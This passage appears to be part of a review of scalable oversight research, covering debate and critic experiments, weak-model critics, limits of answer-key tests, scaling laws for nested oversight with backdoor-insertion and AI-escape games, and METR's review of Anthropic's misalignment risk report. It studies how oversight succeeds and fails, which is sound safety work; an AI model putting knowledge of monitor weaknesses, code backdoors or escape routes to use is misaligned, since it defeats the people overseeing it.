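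Half of the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both answers. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but in an exploratory comparison they did better on the questions the model had got wrong. Kenton and colleagues found the same pattern with AI judges.

The second study gave the overseers much more opportunity to check the answers. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. All of them saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up. The group with suggestions scored 73% and the group without them 74%. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help, so this was not a strong test of guided research.

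More troublingly, doing the research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, including those who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any part of the explanation. Ten other people who did the research without seeing an AI answer scored 73% on average, and two of them beat all 106 participants in the main study. This group is too small to show that seeing the AI's answer lowered scores, but its results give no sign that it helped.

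### When a critic helps a weak judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tried to explain why debate helps in some experiments and not in others. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for it. A critic, another copy of the strong model, then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison condition had no critic. The researchers checked the verdicts against hidden program tests and the puzzles' correct solutions.

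The researchers measured macro-F1, which averages the judge's F1 scores for recognising correct solutions and wrong ones. A judge can't do well on this measure by accepting every solution. They also examined transcripts to see how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
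|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The last two changes are not statistically significant, and the first fell to 7.3 points when the researchers used a simpler prompt. Where the critic helped, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions. For example, it could name an input that would make a program fail, which the judge could then work through. The critic's opening statement provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

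Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps if it is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checks the critic's objections instead of repeating them. In the two pairings without a benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge also checked the objections less. With only five pairings, the study can't show which condition matters more.

The researchers recommend testing both conditions before anyone relies on debate. That is sensible, but testing whether the critic is better than the judge requires correct answers for that kind of task.

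Weaker judges may also do better with a format other than debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement together instead of arguing. Compared with debate, this improved results by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge but reduced them by 3.7% and 2.8% for two stronger judges. These figures come from a single pair of debating models.

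We also can't assume that AI judges behave like human ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used the same debater throughout and measured each judge's accuracy before the debate began. The difference stated in its title suggests that experiments with AI judges could underestimate how much debate helps people.

### Weak models as critics

Jin and colleagues reversed the roles by having a weak model criticise a strong model's answer, which the strong model then revised. The critic only had to suggest a useful direction, such as checking a missing condition, and did not have to solve the problem.

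Qwen3-8B alone solved 71.7% of 60 competition mathematics problems. After criticism from Qwen3-1.7B, which solved only 40.0% itself, it solved 75.0%, a gain of two problems. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, Phi-4's accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1% with a critic about a quarter of its size.

It is unclear how much of this gain came from the criticism, because the strong model working alone did not get a chance to revise. The researchers also reused critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, where they could find any. With 16 attempts per question on IFEval, the strong model alone produced at least one correct answer 77.8% of the time. This rose to 88.0% with the harmful critiques and 90.8% with the normal ones, so most of the gain may have come simply from revising. The content of the criticism seems to matter more on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions,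 where the figures were 83.8% alone, 83.3% with harmful critiques and 90.4% with normal ones.

Jin and colleagues then trained strong models to answer as if they had already received the criticism. On 121 science questions, average accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell back to 39.3% by the end of training. Without the answer key, nobody would know when to stop training. The training also used the key directly, keeping a critique only if the revised answer was correct. The method therefore shows that weak criticism can help when there is another way to identify correct answers, which a weak overseer lacks.

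### From fields with answer keys to fields without them

These experiments all need an answer key, so they use questions that a person or program can answer reliably. People most want to use these oversight methods on questions that nobody can answer reliably, such as whether a research plan is sound or a long-term strategy is safe. Good results in the experiments may not carry over to those questions.

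Hiding the key from a judge who can't solve a programming problem partly recreates the position of a person overseeing a superhuman system. But if the critic names an input that breaks the program, the judge can trace what happens. If the critic instead objects that a research plan rests on a doubtful assumption, the judge may be no better at assessing the objection than the plan. Elasky and colleagues think debate might still help by breaking a vague judgement into smaller claims, but they say their experiments do not test this.

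Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, describes the general issue as external validity, or whether a test's conclusions hold outside the test conditions. A written intelligence test may work well for people, but a dog would score zero because it can't read. An oversight test could fail similarly if it depends on a feature the real task lacks, such as objections that a judge can check.

The gap between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones may also be widening. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) calls it a "growing chasm". For now, this may make open-ended work easier to oversee, because models have less of an advantage over people there. But it also makes verifiable tasks a poorer guide to how models behave on open-ended ones. And overseers might not notice when models overtake them on open-ended tasks,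 because performance there is hard to measure.

Researchers could narrow the gap with questions that nobody can answer yet but that events will settle, such as whether a proposed experiment will work. Overseers would have to judge before the answer key existed. This wouldn't cover questions that never get a clear answer. Consistency checks need no answer key, but they can't detect a model that is consistently wrong.

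### Extrapolating across capability gaps

Supporters of these methods can reply that researchers don't have to test an overseer against a superhuman system directly, because they can measure how success changes as the gap between overseer and model grows, then extend the trend. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) is the most explicit attempt to do this.

They treat oversight as a game between a guard and an opponent who tries to get past it. Each model gets one Elo rating as a guard and another as an opponent, and the usual formula gives the guard's chance of winning:

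P = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

G is the guard's rating in the game and H is the opponent's. The researchers then related these ratings to each model's general ability, as measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' replies.

They first tried a version of Nim in which players take turns adding 1 to 4 to a running total and whoever reaches 21 wins. As models' general ability increased, their skill at the game stayed flat, then rose, then levelled off once they had found the winning strategy, which is to bring the total to 1, 6, 11 and 16.

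The researchers then used four games closer to real oversight. In Debate, the guard is a judge. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy among them. In Backdoor Code, the guard looks for a deliberate flaw in a program. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping in a story told by a third model.

They analysed nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed. Suppose a guard has a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, and each additional point of general ability raises a player's rating in the game by one point. If the final opponent's general ability is 400 points higher than the first guard's, a single step leaves the guard with no advantage and succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, the guard keeps a 200-point advantage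 in each and wins each 76% of the time, so both steps succeed 58% of the time. With four steps, all of them succeed only 52% of the time, because there are more chances to fail. If the game gives the guard no advantage at equal ability, one step is best, but it succeeds only 9% of the time.

These are the estimates for a general gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps for each game:

| Game | Effect of greater general ability | Nested oversight succeeds |
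|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Villagers improve faster than their opponent | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Attackers improve faster than guards | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Monitors improve, the escaping AI hardly does | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate of 51.7% means that oversight added almost nothing, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half of the time. Random play almost never succeeds in the other three games, so Debate's higher success rate does not show that it is much safer.

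Engels and colleagues calculated the success rates for these nested games from straight lines fitted to single games, and no model actually played a nested game. The models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, so the largest gap between any two was 274 points, well short of 400. The calculation also assumes that ratings never level off, but they did in the counting game.

A trend can also have a cause that won't hold for harder questions or later models. More capable judges did better in the debate game, but the questions did not get harder. Recchia and colleagues point out that the better judges may have known more of the answers, in which case their advantage would vanish on questions too hard for them. In Backdoor Code, stronger attackers produced more working flaws, but each one was no harder to detect. If later models learn to hide flaws better, extrapolating from this trend will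 overestimate how often overseers catch them.

Trends also differ between tasks. In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, larger students recovered more of the gap on language tasks and less in chess. Extrapolating to a new field requires knowing which pattern it follows, and finding that out takes an answer key. A trend across more capable models is also not evidence that results on questions with known answers will carry over to questions without them.

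### What developers rely on now

Anthropic has claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

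An argument from limited capabilities doesn't require showing that a weak overseer can control a stronger model. But the argument gets weaker as models become more capable, so a developer who relies on it needs to notice when it no longer holds. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples omitted from the public version of the review also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.
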